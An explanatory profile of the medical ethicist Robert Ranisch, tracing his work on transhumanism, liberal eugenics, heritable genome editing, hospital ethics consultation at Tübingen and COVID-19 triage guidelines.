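# Robert Ranisch: a career in medical ethics from Tübingen to Potsdam

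## Philosophical training and first books, to 2017

Robert Ranisch is a German philosopher who works on medical ethics, the study of what is right in treating patients, running health care and doing medical research. Since April 2021 he has been junior professor of medical ethics with a focus on digitalisation at the University of Potsdam, near Berlin. Before that he led a research unit on the ethics of genome editing at the University of Tübingen, in south-west Germany.

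Medical ethicists come from philosophy, medicine, law and theology. They teach future doctors and nurses and write about contested practices, and many also help with actual cases. For example, a patient may no longer be able to consent, and the relatives and ward staff may disagree about whether to continue treatment. In BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg's *Digital Medical Ethics Network launches ethics counselling in Brandenburg*, Ranisch explains that a trained counsellor then leads a structured discussion among the people involved and looks for a solution they can share that respects both the patient's self-determination and health. The counsellor only makes recommendations. Other ethicists sit on committees that examine clinical trials before they start.

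A junior professorship is the entry rank among German professorships, graded W1 on a pay scale that runs up to W3. Germany introduced it in 2002 so that younger researchers could teach and lead projects without first writing a habilitation, the second large thesis that traditionally opened the way to a chair. The post usually lasts about six years, with a review halfway, but on the tenure track the university makes it permanent if the final evaluation goes well. The library catalogue IxTheo dates Ranisch's W1 post from 1 April 2021. Loop, a website of researcher profiles, lists him as both associate and assistant professor, but the better authority is his employer, the University of Potsdam, whose *My Doctor, the Chatbot?* (2026) still gave his title in July 2026 as junior professor on the tenure track.

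According to a 2021 profile by the University of Potsdam, Ranisch first wanted to study computer science and then thought of training in the arts in Weimar. While taking a general studies programme at the University of Jena, he needed money and designed a new logo for the ethics institute there. He became interested in the institute's work, enrolled in ethics as a minor, and ended up studying philosophy. He then spent time at Warwick and Oxford, followed by a doctorate in biomedical ethics at Düsseldorf and Tübingen. The short biography in BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg's *Potsdam medical ethicist Robert Ranisch appointed to specialised ethics committee* lists Warwick before Jena, but the profile's account suggests that he at least began his studies in Jena.

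Neither biography gives the dates of his degrees or the names of his supervisors, so the year of his doctorate is unclear. His first post at Tübingen is also uncertain. The earliest on record is research associate at the International Centre for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities, which he held when his first English-language collection came out. His doctoral work dealt with the ethics of new technologies, including genetics and digitisation. He sees these two fields as closer than they look, and told the university that genetic engineers and programmers "both enter into a code to change its information".

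### Transhumanism and posthumanism

Ranisch edited *Post- and Transhumanism* (2015), a collection of twenty articles, with the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner. The publisher's copyright line gives the year as 2015, but the Tübingen university library lists the printed book under 2014. The collection was meant to distinguish posthumanism from transhumanism, which people kept confusing, partly because both claim to go beyond humanism and both talk about "the posthuman".

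Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. Its supporters want much longer lives, better memory and intellect, stronger bodies, and in some cases better moral behaviour. The "transhuman" is a transitional stage between the human and the posthuman, a being so heavily altered that it would no longer count as human in the ordinary sense. Some picture the posthuman as a new biological species, others as a cyborg or a mind without a body. The editors trace the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used it in a milder sense in 1957. He envisaged "man remaining man", with much of the change coming from better social conditions. By 1989 the futurist FM-2030 was arguing that mortality was the most urgent human problem, ahead of any social or political one. Ranisch and Sorgner call the movement a "hyper-humanism" because it keeps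 and intensifies the Enlightenment's faith in reason, science and the individual.

Posthumanism, as the editors describe it, challenges the idea of the human and does not require changing the body. Its writers come mainly from continental philosophy, feminism and cultural theory. They think that the humanist picture of "man" rests on bad oppositions (mind and body, human and animal, nature and culture) and has done harm. Many postmodern thinkers would agree, so the editors reserve the term "posthumanist" for those who question the human by thinking about people's entanglement with technology.

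For the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, a person with no implants and no altered genes can already be posthuman, because the change lies in how people understand themselves. A transhumanist would say that the same person has not yet begun to become posthuman. Hayles also rejected what she called "fantasies of unlimited power and disembodied immortality".

The editors also describe bioliberals, the group that matters most for Ranisch's later work. Bioliberals are academic bioethicists, often with utilitarian sympathies, who share many transhumanist hopes but do not necessarily want people to become something other than human. They debate questions such as whether healthy people may take drugs to think better and whether parents may select their children for certain genetic traits. Some, such as the British philosopher John Harris, regard enhancement as a moral duty.

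In the chapter on morality, which he wrote himself, Ranisch describes two strands of transhumanist ethics that are hard to reconcile. The first is about liberty. It starts from morphological freedom, which Riggio (2015), in *A Transhuman Remains All Too Human*, explains as the old liberal freedom from interference applied to the body, so that people may alter themselves as they please. This strand also includes reproductive freedom and the harm principle, which limits a person's liberty only where its use would harm others. The second strand is about improvement. It includes perfectionism, the view that some traits and ways of living are better regardless of what anyone wants, and it leads to an obligation to enhance.

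Ranisch places transhumanist morality "between neutrality and perfectionism", and the tension between the two affects parents first. On the neutral view, nobody may rank ways of living, so a mother who turns down a genetic enhancement for her child has done nothing wrong. On the perfectionist view, more health and intelligence are simply better, so she has failed the child. A transhumanist can reply that the law should leave her alone while morality criticises her. This removes the contradiction for the state but does little for the mother, who may legally refuse the enhancement but is still judged wrong for refusing it.

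Reviewers noticed the collection mostly for pairing posthumanism with transhumanism. Lemmens (2015), in *R. Ranisch and S. Sorgner (eds.), Post- and transhumanism*, thought it might well be the first book to address both explicitly and in relation to each other. Kevin LaGrandeur's *Book review* (2015) of the collection appeared in the journal of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist platform where Sorgner was a fellow.

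Adam Riggio was far more critical. He found the volume informative about transhumanism but thought its premise rested on a "false equivalency", because the two movements share little beyond a vague wish to overcome the human. He also complained that many contributors favoured transhumanism, which he considered the shallower of the two. He agreed with Ranisch that much of the transhumanist movement is fundamentally bioliberal, and based his own criticism of the movement on that point. He argued that a society that lets machines do all the hard work gives up the striving through which people become better.

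Riggio's complaint about the premise has some force against a book that names both posthumanism and transhumanism in its title, but less against the editors' introduction, which is mostly about the differences between the two. He also overstates his case when he writes that virtually all the contributors treat posthumanism as purely critical, since Ranisch and Sorgner say outright that it has positive political aims as well.

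### The duty to choose the best child

The dispute between freedom and obligation becomes practical in embryo selection. Doctors fertilise several eggs in the laboratory, test a few cells from each embryo (preimplantation genetic diagnosis) and transfer only some of the embryos to the womb. In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed a rule for such choices, which he called procreative beneficence, under which parents should select, of the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life.

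Ranisch replied in a German book chapter whose title phrases the rule as a commandment, *Du sollst das beste Kind wählen!* ("Thou shalt choose the best child!") (Ranisch, 2015). It appeared in Ranisch, Schuol and Rockoff's *Selbstgestaltung des Menschen durch Biotechniken* (2015), a volume on how people reshape themselves through biotechnology. According to its subtitle, the chapter is a critique of the concept of duty in procreative beneficence, which is a narrower target than embryo selection itself. Someone can think it sensible to pick the healthiest embryo and still deny that parents have a duty to do so.

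A duty is normally owed to somebody, and here it is hard to say to whom. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, after Derek Parfit's work of the 1980s. Suppose a couple can transfer either a healthy embryo or one that will develop a chronic illness, and they choose the second. Harming people is usually understood as making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. But if the couple had chosen the healthy embryo, a different child would have been born and the ill child would never have existed. So on this understanding, the choice has harmed nobody as long as the ill child's life is worth living.

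The exception is a life so bad that it would have been better never to begin it, which ethicists and lawyers call wrongful life. Heritable genome editing complicates the argument because it changes an embryo's DNA rather than selecting a different embryo, so the same child might have been born healthy.

Anyone who still thinks the couple did something wrong can either find a kind of harm or wrong that doesn't depend on the comparison, or say that an act may be wrong without wronging anyone, simply because the world contains less well-being than it might have. Procreative beneficence relies on the second idea, which makes "duty" an awkward word for it.

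### *Liberale Eugenik?* and its three families of principles

Ranisch discusses the questions of the two chapters at length in *Liberale Eugenik?* (2021), a German monograph of over 400 pages. The book may be his doctoral thesis, since the subject fits and it opens with aims and remarks on method, as German dissertations usually do. This is a guess, because the university biographies don't give the thesis title.

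Liberal eugenics is the position that parents, not the state, may choose the genetic traits of their children. Its defenders say this distinguishes it from early twentieth-century eugenics, in which governments decided who should reproduce. Ranisch tests this claim against history before turning to the philosophy, and follows eugenic thinking past 1945 into human genetics and early bioethics. The University of Jena's *Bioethische Fragestellungen im Unterricht*, a text for school teachers, uses his phrase about the "Zählebigkeit" (stubborn survival) of old eugenic ideas.

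In Germany, the debate over liberal eugenics had mostly followed Jürgen Habermas. Beier and Wiesemann (2010) recount in *Die Dialektik der Elternschaft im Zeitalter der Reprogenetik* that it had centred on whether deliberate intervention in people's bodily make-up endangers their autonomy and self-understanding. Ranisch devotes a chapter to this worry and to Anja Karnein's related argument that one generation could come to dominate the next. He also criticises the assumption that leaving things to nature is neutral, and closes the chapter with what he calls an unavoidable "parentalism". This seems partly right, since parents who decline a test they have been offered are also making a decision about their child.

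The last and longest part of the book compares three families of principles for choosing among possible children. In a made-up case that shows how they differ, a deaf couple has three embryos after fertility treatment. Each embryo has a score for how well the child's life is likely to go, and a life that scores below zero is not worth living. Embryo A would become a hearing child and scores 80. Embryo B would inherit the parents' deafness and scores 60. Embryo C would have a painful illness and scores 20. The parents would like B, a child who shares their language and their world.

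| Family | Rule in its simplest form | Embryos the couple may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Follow the parents' wishes, provided the child's life is worth living | A, B or C |
| Threshold | The child's prospects must reach a decent level, here set at 50 | A or B |
| Maximising | Choose the child with the best prospects | A |

The first two rules allow the couple to have the child they want, but the third does not. That result depends on the scores. Many deaf people would reject the 20-point difference between A and B, and if they are right, the two embryos tie and even the maximising rule allows B. Before applying the principles, Ranisch therefore spends a chapter on whether anyone can judge the quality of a future person's life in advance.

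He gives another chapter to uncertainty. Suppose A's score of 80 is an average of two possible outcomes, a 90 per cent chance of 88 and a 10 per cent chance of 8, while B is certain to score 60. A couple that goes by the average still chooses A, but a couple that wants to avoid the worst outcome chooses B. If the parents choose A and the bad outcome occurs, an objective consequentialist, who judges acts by their actual results, will say they chose wrongly, while a subjective consequentialist, who judges by what they could expect at the time, will say they chose well. "Choose the best child" can therefore mean different things, depending on how one treats risk.

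Ranisch raises the serious objection that maximising principles burden prospective parents. If parents must have the best child they can, it is hard to see why the demand should apply only to couples already in a fertility clinic, or why those couples should stop after one round of treatment when another might produce a better embryo. He also considers an easier case, in which maximisers have a good answer. When the better embryo is already in the dish and choosing it adds no burden, a threshold principle lets the parents give up well-being for no reason.

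Ranisch has opposed treating the choice of the best child as a plain duty since the 2015 chapter. In the book, he reaches a conclusion about the three families only after the chapter on maximising. The chapter headings don't show whether he replaces that duty with a threshold or leaves parents free to choose above the minimum of a life worth living.

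## The genome-editing ethics unit at Tübingen, from 2017

From 2017, Ranisch headed a research unit at Tübingen that worked on the ethics of editing the genomes of embryos. Genome editing would let doctors change an embryo, whereas embryo selection lets parents choose among the embryos they have.

Genome editing changes DNA at a chosen point. The usual tool is CRISPR/Cas9, which scientists adapted from a defence that bacteria use against viruses. According to *Genome Editing in Human Medicine*, an introduction from the German Reference Centre for Ethics in the Life Sciences (DRZE), a strand of RNA finds the matching stretch of DNA, the protein Cas9 cuts it, and the cell repairs the cut. The repair can switch a gene off or insert a new sequence that the scientists supply.

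Doctors can edit the cells of a patient's body, making changes that the patient's children don't inherit. Britain approved the first such treatment, exa-cel, in November 2023 for sickle cell disease, a painful inherited blood disorder. Presser and Bartram explain in *Human Genome Editing* that doctors take blood-forming stem cells out of the patient and edit them to make a kind of haemoglobin that the body normally makes only before birth. They then destroy the patient's remaining stem cells with chemotherapy and put the edited ones back. The treatment costs about two million euros, and the patient can still pass the sickle cell variant on to any children.

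Heritable genome editing, also called germline editing, changes an egg, a sperm or an early embryo. If the edit works in a one-cell embryo, every later cell carries it, including the eggs or sperm that produce the next generation. Mistakes are passed on in the same way. Cas9 may cut in the wrong place (an off-target effect), or the edit may occur in only some of the embryo's cells (mosaicism). Testing the embryo before transfer doesn't reliably detect either fault, because the laboratory examines only the cells it removes, not those that will become the child.

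### The unit and its lectures

The unit, "Ethics of Genome Editing", belonged to Tübingen's Institute for Ethics and History of Medicine. According to the University of Potsdam, Ranisch headed it from 2017, which is also the earliest date on record for the unit. Urban Wiesing, a professor at the institute, organised the unit's public lectures with him but did not co-write any of the papers below.

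It is unclear who funded the unit. The foundation Dr. Kurt und Irmgard Meister-Stiftung supported Gardar Arnason's work on Ranisch, Trettenbach and Arnason's *Initial heritable genome editing* (2022), but it may not have funded anything else. It is also unclear when Ranisch stopped leading the unit. He moved to Potsdam in April 2021, but his new university still described him as the unit's head that August, and the 2022 paper lists addresses for him in both Tübingen and Potsdam. He therefore probably led the unit for at least some months after the move, and he kept his Tübingen affiliation for longer.

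The lectures ran in the summer semester of 2019, with the biologist and ethicist Thomas Potthast as third organiser. The poster, the University of Tübingen's *Genom-Editierung* (2019), lists Ranisch as giving the introduction on 18 April. Marius Ueffing of the university hospital then spoke about the step from gene surgery to gene design, and the moral theologian Franz-Josef Bormann asked whether medicine was on its way to designer humans. Bettina Schöne-Seifert, a medical ethicist from Münster who had just written about the event that made the subject urgent, spoke on 16 May.

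### The twins

In late November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by targeting CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter immune cells. The news broke just before an international summit on gene editing in Hong Kong. A court in Shenzhen later sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

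Almost everyone condemned He Jiankui. Schöne-Seifert (2019) observed in *„Russisches Roulette“ in der Genforschung am Menschen?* that some critics thought nobody should ever alter the human gene pool. Others did not object to correcting harmful mutations one day, and were angry that he had both endangered two children and discredited the research. She shared the second view, and warned German opinion leaders against treating He as the man who had ended the whole field.

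The summit's organisers took a similar view. They thought the risks were still too great for clinical trials, but added that it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials". Other scientists called for a moratorium. The scandal strengthened calls for a ban, but it also led prominent institutions to plan how to edit embryos more responsibly than He had.

Ranisch described the long-term consequences for children and grandchildren as a question for all humankind. He did not want to restrict the freedom of research, but said that inventors must always consider what their inventions will lead to, and pointed out that societies had managed to pull back from nuclear energy and the combustion engine. For new technologies in general, he proposed asking "How can we do this well?" instead of "Are we allowed to do this at all?", because the people acting have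 to take responsibility for how they do it.

This question is better suited to a technology that is coming anyway than to one a society could still reject, because asking how to edit embryos well assumes that somebody will edit them. Ranisch's own examples of backpedalling suggest that he didn't mean to rule out refusal, and his papers also discuss at length whether anyone should edit embryos at all.

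He also took the question to the public through "ZukunftMensch" (roughly, "future human"), a project he ran with his colleague Julia Diekämper and the Museum für Naturkunde, Berlin's natural history museum. The project used the twins' birth to get people talking about changes to the human genome. The team went into cinemas and pubs and asked people to write greeting cards to the two girls and to the researcher responsible. Writing to the girls meant addressing them as children who have to live with the result. In 2021 the project won Ranisch and Diekämper the Tübingen Early-Career Prize for Science Communication.

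### Editing or selecting?

In *Germline genome editing versus preimplantation genetic diagnosis*, Ranisch (2019) addressed why anyone should take the risk of editing an embryo if parents can already avoid a disease by choosing a healthy one. The journal *Bioethics* published the article online in August 2019 and in print in 2020.

The answer depends first on how the disease is inherited. Everyone has two copies of most genes and passes on one of them at random. A recessive disease such as cystic fibrosis appears only when both copies are faulty. If both parents are healthy carriers, with one faulty copy each, any given embryo has a one in four chance (½ × ½) of having the disease. On average, half of their embryos will be carriers and a quarter will have no faulty copy, so the parents can usually select an unaffected embryo. But if both parents have the disease, neither has a healthy copy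 to pass on, and there is no unaffected embryo to select.

A dominant disease needs only one faulty copy, which makes selection harder. Suppose a clinic obtains four embryos from each of these couples:

| Parents | Embryos with the disease, on average | Chance that all four have it |
|---|---|---|
| Recessive disease, both parents carriers | 1 in 4 | 0.4% |
| Recessive disease, one parent ill and the other a carrier | 1 in 2 | 6% |
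| Dominant disease, each parent with one faulty copy | 3 in 4 | 32% |
| Recessive disease, both parents ill | all | 100% |
| Dominant disease, one parent with two faulty copies | all | 100% |

Selection is useless only in the last two rows. In the third, it often fails for lack of embryos, and real clinics may have fewer than four. Ranisch cites a calculation that more than 120 fertility cycles with genetic testing in Britain every year each yield only one viable embryo. Editing could then rescue an embryo that the clinic would otherwise throw away. For common illnesses that depend on many genes, such as diabetes, selection would need an enormous number of embryos. Editing might in theory do better, but every additional cut adds risk, and he calls this advantage speculative.

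Critics of germline editing often reply that couples with no unaffected embryos are extremely rare. Ranisch answers that rarity is no reason to forbid those few couples the chance of a healthy child. This argument works against a ban, but less well as a reason to fund the research, which uses up embryos and money that could go to more common problems. He also acknowledges assuming that the couple wants a genetically related child. Most of the couples in the table could have a healthy child without editing if they used donated eggs or sperm, so his case depends heavily on that wish, and he leaves its moral weight open.

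Ranisch shows that in practice editing would save few of the embryos that selection discards, although some people think it morally better for that reason, even where both methods would work. A clinic would have to test the embryos to find the affected ones, and once it had found healthy ones, it would have no reason not to transfer those. Editing also works best at or just after fertilisation, when a test would destroy the embryo. The clinic could edit without knowing which embryos were affected and risk damaging healthy ones, or it could wait for the test and accept more mosaicism. Either way, it would test again afterwards and discard the embryos in which editing had failed.

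The other moral argument is that editing benefits the child. Ranisch imagines a couple who, unless they intervene, will have Ana, a child with a genetic disease. They can edit the embryo so that Ana is born healthy, or select a different embryo and have another healthy child, Ben. Editing seems to benefit Ana in a way that selection benefits nobody, since Ben would not otherwise have existed.

This gives a moral advantage only on the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome cannot be better unless it is better for some particular person. The non-identity problem makes that view hard to accept, since it implies that deliberately selecting a sick embryo is not wrong. Many defenders make an exception for wrongful life, but Ranisch thinks the exception is ad hoc, because even then there is nobody for whom non-existence would have been better.

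A softer version counts both the general amount of well-being and the benefit to a particular person. Ranisch objects that this makes a cured child a better result than a child who was always healthy, so a couple able to conceive naturally ought to prefer a sick embryo and cure it. That objection seems a little hasty. Setting a broken leg benefits the patient, but this is no reason to break legs in order to set them. Similarly, the benefit of a cure may count only once it is settled that the embryo will become a child. But then it gives no reason to choose a sick embryo over a healthy one, so Ranisch's main point still holds.

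He ends with what he calls "a weak case" for germline editing. He argues that some research and development is justified because editing is the only way a few couples could have a healthy child of their own.

### Who should make the rules

He Jiankui's experiment also raised a problem that no single country could solve, since scientists and patients can cross borders. In *Ordo-Responsibility for Germline Gene Editing*, Ranisch, Rudolph and colleagues (2020) proposed a global framework based on shared rules ("ordo" is Latin for "order"). Their approach is pragmatic because it starts from values that people around the world already accept, above all human dignity and human rights, and aims at rules that states could put into practice. The article explains how to find such rules, sketches a route to an international framework and discusses its minimum requirements.

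People who agree on human dignity disagree about what follows from it. In 1982 the Council of Europe's assembly derived from it a right to inherit genes that nobody has artificially changed. Others see no conflict between dignity and preventing a disease. Ranisch took up this dispute in *Beyond safety* (Almeida and Ranisch, 2022), a paper with Mara Almeida that sorts the arguments about heritable editing into three kinds. Pragmatic arguments concern safety, effectiveness and alternatives, and can change with new laboratory results. Sociopolitical arguments concern effects such as inequality, which good policy might reduce. Categorical arguments are that some acts are wrong however safe they become.

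Almeida and Ranisch observe that official reports in the early 1980s discussed fears of "playing God" and said little about safety. By 2020, an international commission on heritable editing had published a report that left the ethics aside. They suspect that the debate had stalled with the older questions still unanswered, and that regulators were under pressure to move on.

They don't simply side with the categorical arguments, however. They respond to the idea that people must preserve an intact human genome by pointing out that each person is born with about 60 new mutations. They are also cautious about the popular principle that parents should give a child only traits useful for any kind of life, since a build that suits a basketball player is a handicap for a jockey. They want the public to discuss such matters before experts reduce them to a question of risk.

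### A pathway with obstacles

*Initial heritable genome editing*, published online in November 2022 and in print in 2023, examines what would have to happen before anyone could responsibly run a first trial. Ranisch, Trettenbach and Arnason begin with what they call the "translational dilemma": nobody may run the trial until the procedure is safe enough, but only the trial can show whether it is. Other first trials in humans face the same difficulty, but their subjects can usually consent to the risk.

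The child in an editing trial can't, and according to the paper that child's position is stranger than Ana's. Ana would have existed with or without the edit, but a child in a real trial exists because of the experiment. Without it, the couple might have had a different child or none. It is therefore doubtful that the child benefits at all, even if everything goes well. The three authors leave this open, but they suggest dropping the phrase "germline therapy" because it may lead parents to expect a treatment when the main purpose is to test a procedure. This view is noticeably less enthusiastic than the one in the 2019 article.

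The first step in the pathway is to consider alternatives to genome editing. He Jiankui's experiment fails this step because doctors can already prevent and treat HIV by safer means. He also could not excuse it as a last resort for individual patients. The Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's code for research, allows untested treatments in some such cases, but the authors call it highly unethical to use that exception to get around the rules for experiments.

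Reliable laboratory and animal data are needed next, but medicine in general has a poor record of producing them. The paper cites a review of over 700 preclinical studies submitted to ethics boards at German university hospitals. Most of the studies lacked basic precautions such as randomisation. Someone then has to choose the disease. An international commission wanted to begin with serious single-gene disorders, but "serious" has no agreed definition, so the paper adapts criteria from the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences. The child has more to gain when the disease is more serious, but the paper warns that the child also has more to lose if the edit fails.

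The paper gives little weight to the embryo's inability to consent, since parents decide many things for children who don't exist yet. It is more concerned with the parents' own consent. A trial is acceptable only if a couple has no reasonable alternative, but such a couple will find almost any risk worth taking, which makes the trial hard to refuse.

During the trial, the researchers need a standard for "safe enough". They could require that editing cause no unintended changes, or no more than occur naturally. Julian Savulescu and the philosopher Peter Singer had suggested that the risks should be no worse than the fate of the unedited embryos. The paper replies that the couple could also have no child, in which case nobody would suffer either fate. The mother faces risks too, but she had mostly been left out of earlier discussions. A document that may be He's consent form assumed that a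 couple could begin again "after the abortion" if the fetus had genetic defects. The paper holds that no trial may oblige a woman to end or continue a pregnancy.

Afterwards, doctors would have to monitor the children, and perhaps their children, for decades. This has proved difficult with mitochondrial replacement, a related fertility technique, because some parents refused to have their children monitored and others moved away. A grandchild might learn of the editing only when a researcher called with bad news. By then the original team would have retired or died. The paper does not claim to solve the dilemma it begins with, and it describes obstacles more than ways to overcome them.

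### Disability and justice

Critics object even to the word "pathway". In Gen-ethisches Netzwerk's *Just do it?*, Daniel Papillon of the International Coalition to Stop Designer Babies puts the American academies' plans for a "translational pathway" under the heading "Let's just do it". Ranisch and his co-authors use the same term in their title. They offer much less encouragement than "Let's just do it", but they accept the task the summit had set.

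Gregor Wolbring, a professor of disability studies, calls the debate about safety a red herring, because a perfectly safe technique could still harm disabled people. In 2024 a coalition of feminist and disability-rights advocates made a related case in eleven principles. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Social Justice and Human Rights Principles for Global Deliberations* presents them as the first document to put gender justice, disability rights and human rights at the centre of the subject. These critics agree with Almeida and Ranisch, who had already said that safety was too narrow a test.

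They disagree about the expressivist objection, which holds that screening out a condition expresses contempt for people who live with it. Almeida and Ranisch reply that parents who want a child without a disease need not think less of anyone who has it, and that for severe diseases the objection is too weak to justify denying them the option. This reply is fair to the parents, but it doesn't help much with an official list of conditions "serious" enough to edit, because a state that draws up such a list does pass judgement on those conditions. The 2022 paper avoids the hardest case by suggesting that genetic deafness would arguably not qualify.

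The papers offer less on social justice. Almeida and Ranisch report both the fear that the rich will buy genetic advantages for their children and the hope that editing could reduce natural genetic inequalities. They recommend involving a broad range of people in the discussion. The first approved editing treatment for body cells costs around two million euros, so the fear looks better founded than the hope.

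By the mid-2020s heritable editing was still far from ordinary medicine. The third international summit, in 2023, called it "unacceptable at this time", and most countries with laws on it, including Germany, forbid it. Specialists still debated the conditions for a first use. Under one proposal, clinics would edit a whole batch of embryos only if they expected all of them to have the disease. Otherwise they would select among the embryos, try another fertility cycle if that failed, and edit only as a last resort. This is close to what Ranisch's 2019 argument implies. A 2024 reply, *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos should not be subject to overly stringent restrictions*, accepted the call for caution but argued that the conditions were too strict.

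## Hospital ethics, the pandemic and the move to Potsdam, to 2021

While he led the genome-editing unit, Ranisch was also managing director of the Clinical Ethics Committee at Tübingen University Hospital, where staff needed advice at short notice about patients on the wards. It is unclear when he took the post or gave it up, but he had left by 2023, when a hospital leaflet named Christiane Burmeister as managing director (Universitätsklinikum Tübingen, 2023).

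### The committee and its cases

Hospitals in the United States began setting up ethics committees in the 1980s, and German hospitals followed. Tübingen was early by German standards, with a discussion group on clinical ethics in the 1980s and Germany's first chair of medical ethics in 1998. The hospital's board founded its ethics committee in 2004 on the initiative of employees. *Das Tübinger Modell der „Ethikbeauftragten der Station“* ("The Tübingen model of ward ethics officers"; Ranisch, Riedel and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The committee's 18 members include doctors, nurses, chaplains, specialists in medical law and the hospital's commercial director. They write guidelines for recurring problems, organise training and advise on individual cases.

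In his interview with the University of Potsdam, Ranisch gave a patient who cannot consent as an example of such a case. A hypothetical patient of this kind is a woman of 82 who has had a severe stroke, can't speak or swallow, and left no written instructions. The senior doctor wants to put a feeding tube through the wall of her stomach. Her daughter objects that her mother had always dreaded ending up like a neighbour who lay in a nursing home for years. Her son wants the doctors to do everything they can. A night nurse has seen her pull at the thinner tube in her nose, but doesn't know whether that means anything.

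The ward calls the committee, and the managing director arranges for a trained moderator. The moderator first asks about the medical facts, such as how likely the patient is to swallow again. The group then tries to work out what she would have decided. Her children's wishes matter here only as evidence of hers. The remark about the neighbour is also evidence, though weak, because the neighbour may have had a different illness. If her wishes remain unclear, the group asks what would be best for her. It might recommend feeding her for four weeks and then meeting again to see whether she has improved. The decision stays with the doctor and whoever legally represents her.

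At Tübingen these meetings often bring together more than ten parties, and the aim is a solution everyone can accept. Committees differ on how far a moderator should go beyond that. According to *Is there a need for a clear advice?*, the founders of the committee at Aachen, a university hospital of similar size, wanted consultations to do more than help people reach agreement.

The Tübingen committee received about 30 requests a year in a hospital with more than 74,000 inpatients, or roughly one for every 2,500 patients. Most treatment causes no moral dispute, so this rate alone doesn't show that the hospital needed more consultations. But most requests came from doctors, often on wards that had made requests before, which suggests that factors other than need also affected who asked for a consultation.

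### Ethics officers on the wards

Ranisch and his colleagues list several reasons why staff didn't call. Many hardly knew the service existed. Nurses seemed reluctant to use it, and studies elsewhere suggest they worry about bypassing doctors. Wards tended to wait until a conflict was acute, and by then it was complicated and took up a lot of people's time. Afterwards the moderator left and seldom followed up on the case. Ranisch and his colleagues acknowledge that their evidence, which comes from conversations with staff and about fifteen years of practice, is partly anecdotal.

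Two German critics of hospital ethics, Meinolfus Strätling and Beate Sedemund-Adib, had complained that hospitals handed moral problems to outside experts, many of whom knew little of clinical work, instead of strengthening the judgement of doctors and nurses. The Tübingen group kept the committee but partly addressed this criticism from 2020 by also training nurses as ethics officers for their own wards.

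The officers are volunteers, ideally with at least five years' experience in their field. The group started with nurses because they are the hospital's largest profession and are close to patients, and because doctors often rotate between wards. It also hoped to reduce moral distress, the strain on people who think they know what is right but cannot do it.

In the stroke case, the night nurse would first talk to the officer on her ward. If they couldn't settle the matter, they would consult the ethics trainers, colleagues who train the officers. As a third step, the officer would lead a short discussion within the treating team, which doesn't have to wait for a crisis. The ward would call the committee only after that.

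These steps come from METAP, an earlier model for ethical decisions at the bedside. *How to introduce medical ethics at the bedside* describes its introduction in three intensive care units and two geriatric wards from 2009, when those institutions mostly lacked the last step, a full ethics consultation. Tübingen, by contrast, had offered full consultations for years but had little in place for the earlier steps.

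The plan was to train 60 to 80 officers by 2024, with one for every 20 beds in intensive care and one for every 30 elsewhere. By the end of 2020 the trainers had taught the first 14, from the intensive care units and neighbouring wards. The officers were highly motivated and said they noticed ethical questions more. There were no results yet on whether nurses asked for help more often or felt less distress.

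The hospital had begun to survey nurses on the first wards between March and July 2020, and planned to repeat the survey every two years. Those months coincided with the first wave of the pandemic, so if distress fell later, either the officers or the end of the emergency might be the reason. Comparing these wards with wards that had no officer yet would help separate the two explanations, and the gradual introduction of officers made that comparison possible.

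The officers also ran short of time and had difficulty with the hospital's hierarchy. The hierarchy seems the more serious problem, because the project was meant to help nurses speak up, and about four days of training don't change who makes the decisions on a ward. The rules also keep understaffing out of the regular ward discussions. That makes some sense, because a ward team can't hire nurses, but it excludes one of the sources of strain identified in the paper.

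### Ebola and triage

On his winter holiday in early 2020, Ranisch still thought COVID-19 would be over in a month or two. Back in Tübingen, he and his colleagues in the professional association of medical ethicists began to discuss triage, which means deciding whom to treat when not everyone can be treated. They also asked how to distribute future vaccines and what privileges vaccinated people should have. "Nobody wanted to hear anything like that," he told the University of Potsdam. People accused the ethicists of pessimism.

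He had dealt with similar questions during an Ebola epidemic in Central Africa, where the problem was how to save as many people as possible with the few local resources. Medical staff also needed training for the conflicts that such decisions cause. He gives no dates and doesn't describe his own part in detail. Given the region, he probably means the outbreak of 2018 to 2020 in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which Wilhelmy, Ulrich and Groß (2021) mention alongside COVID-19. They also mention a 2015 World Health Organization training manual on ethics in epidemics, so the idea of such training was not new.

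In March 2020, hospitals in several European countries could no longer ventilate every patient who needed it. In *Entscheidungen unter akutem Ressourcenmangel* ("Decisions under acute scarcity of resources"), Ehni, Wiesing and Ranisch (2020) compared the triage recommendations of five countries. They also published a comparison in English, *Saving the most lives* (2021), named after the recommendations' stated goal.

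Saving the most lives means using the available beds and ventilators so that as many patients as possible survive. This can mean passing over the sickest patient or the one who arrived first. Each life counts equally, however many years the patient has left.

Suppose, for example, that a hospital has one ventilator for the next three weeks. Patient A would need it for all three weeks and would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving. Patients B, C and D will arrive a week apart, and each would need it for one week and have an 80 per cent chance. None of the four would survive without it. Giving the ventilator to A saves 0.5 lives on average, while keeping it for the other three saves 2.4 (3 × 0.8). The numbers are almost the same if A was put on the ventilator this morning, so a hospital that wanted only to save the most lives would take A off it.

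*Ethics guidelines on COVID-19 triage* compares the national guidelines of Italy, Switzerland, Austria, Germany, Britain and Belgium. According to a summary by Indiana CTSI, an American research institute, all six applied the same criteria to patients with and without COVID-19. None relied on a lottery or on first come, first served as a general rule. All used prognosis, but they differed in how to assess it. Italian doctors were to consider life expectancy as well as the chance of survival, and British doctors were to use a frailty scale before admitting anyone to intensive care.

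Such differences affect who gets a bed. If a woman of 40 and a man of 75 have the same chance of surviving, the goal of saving the most lives gives no reason to prefer either, but the goal of saving the most years of life favours the woman because of her longer life expectancy. Many guidelines also called for respecting patients' wishes, but *Ethical Guidance for Hard Decisions* found that only a minority explicitly made them part of triage.

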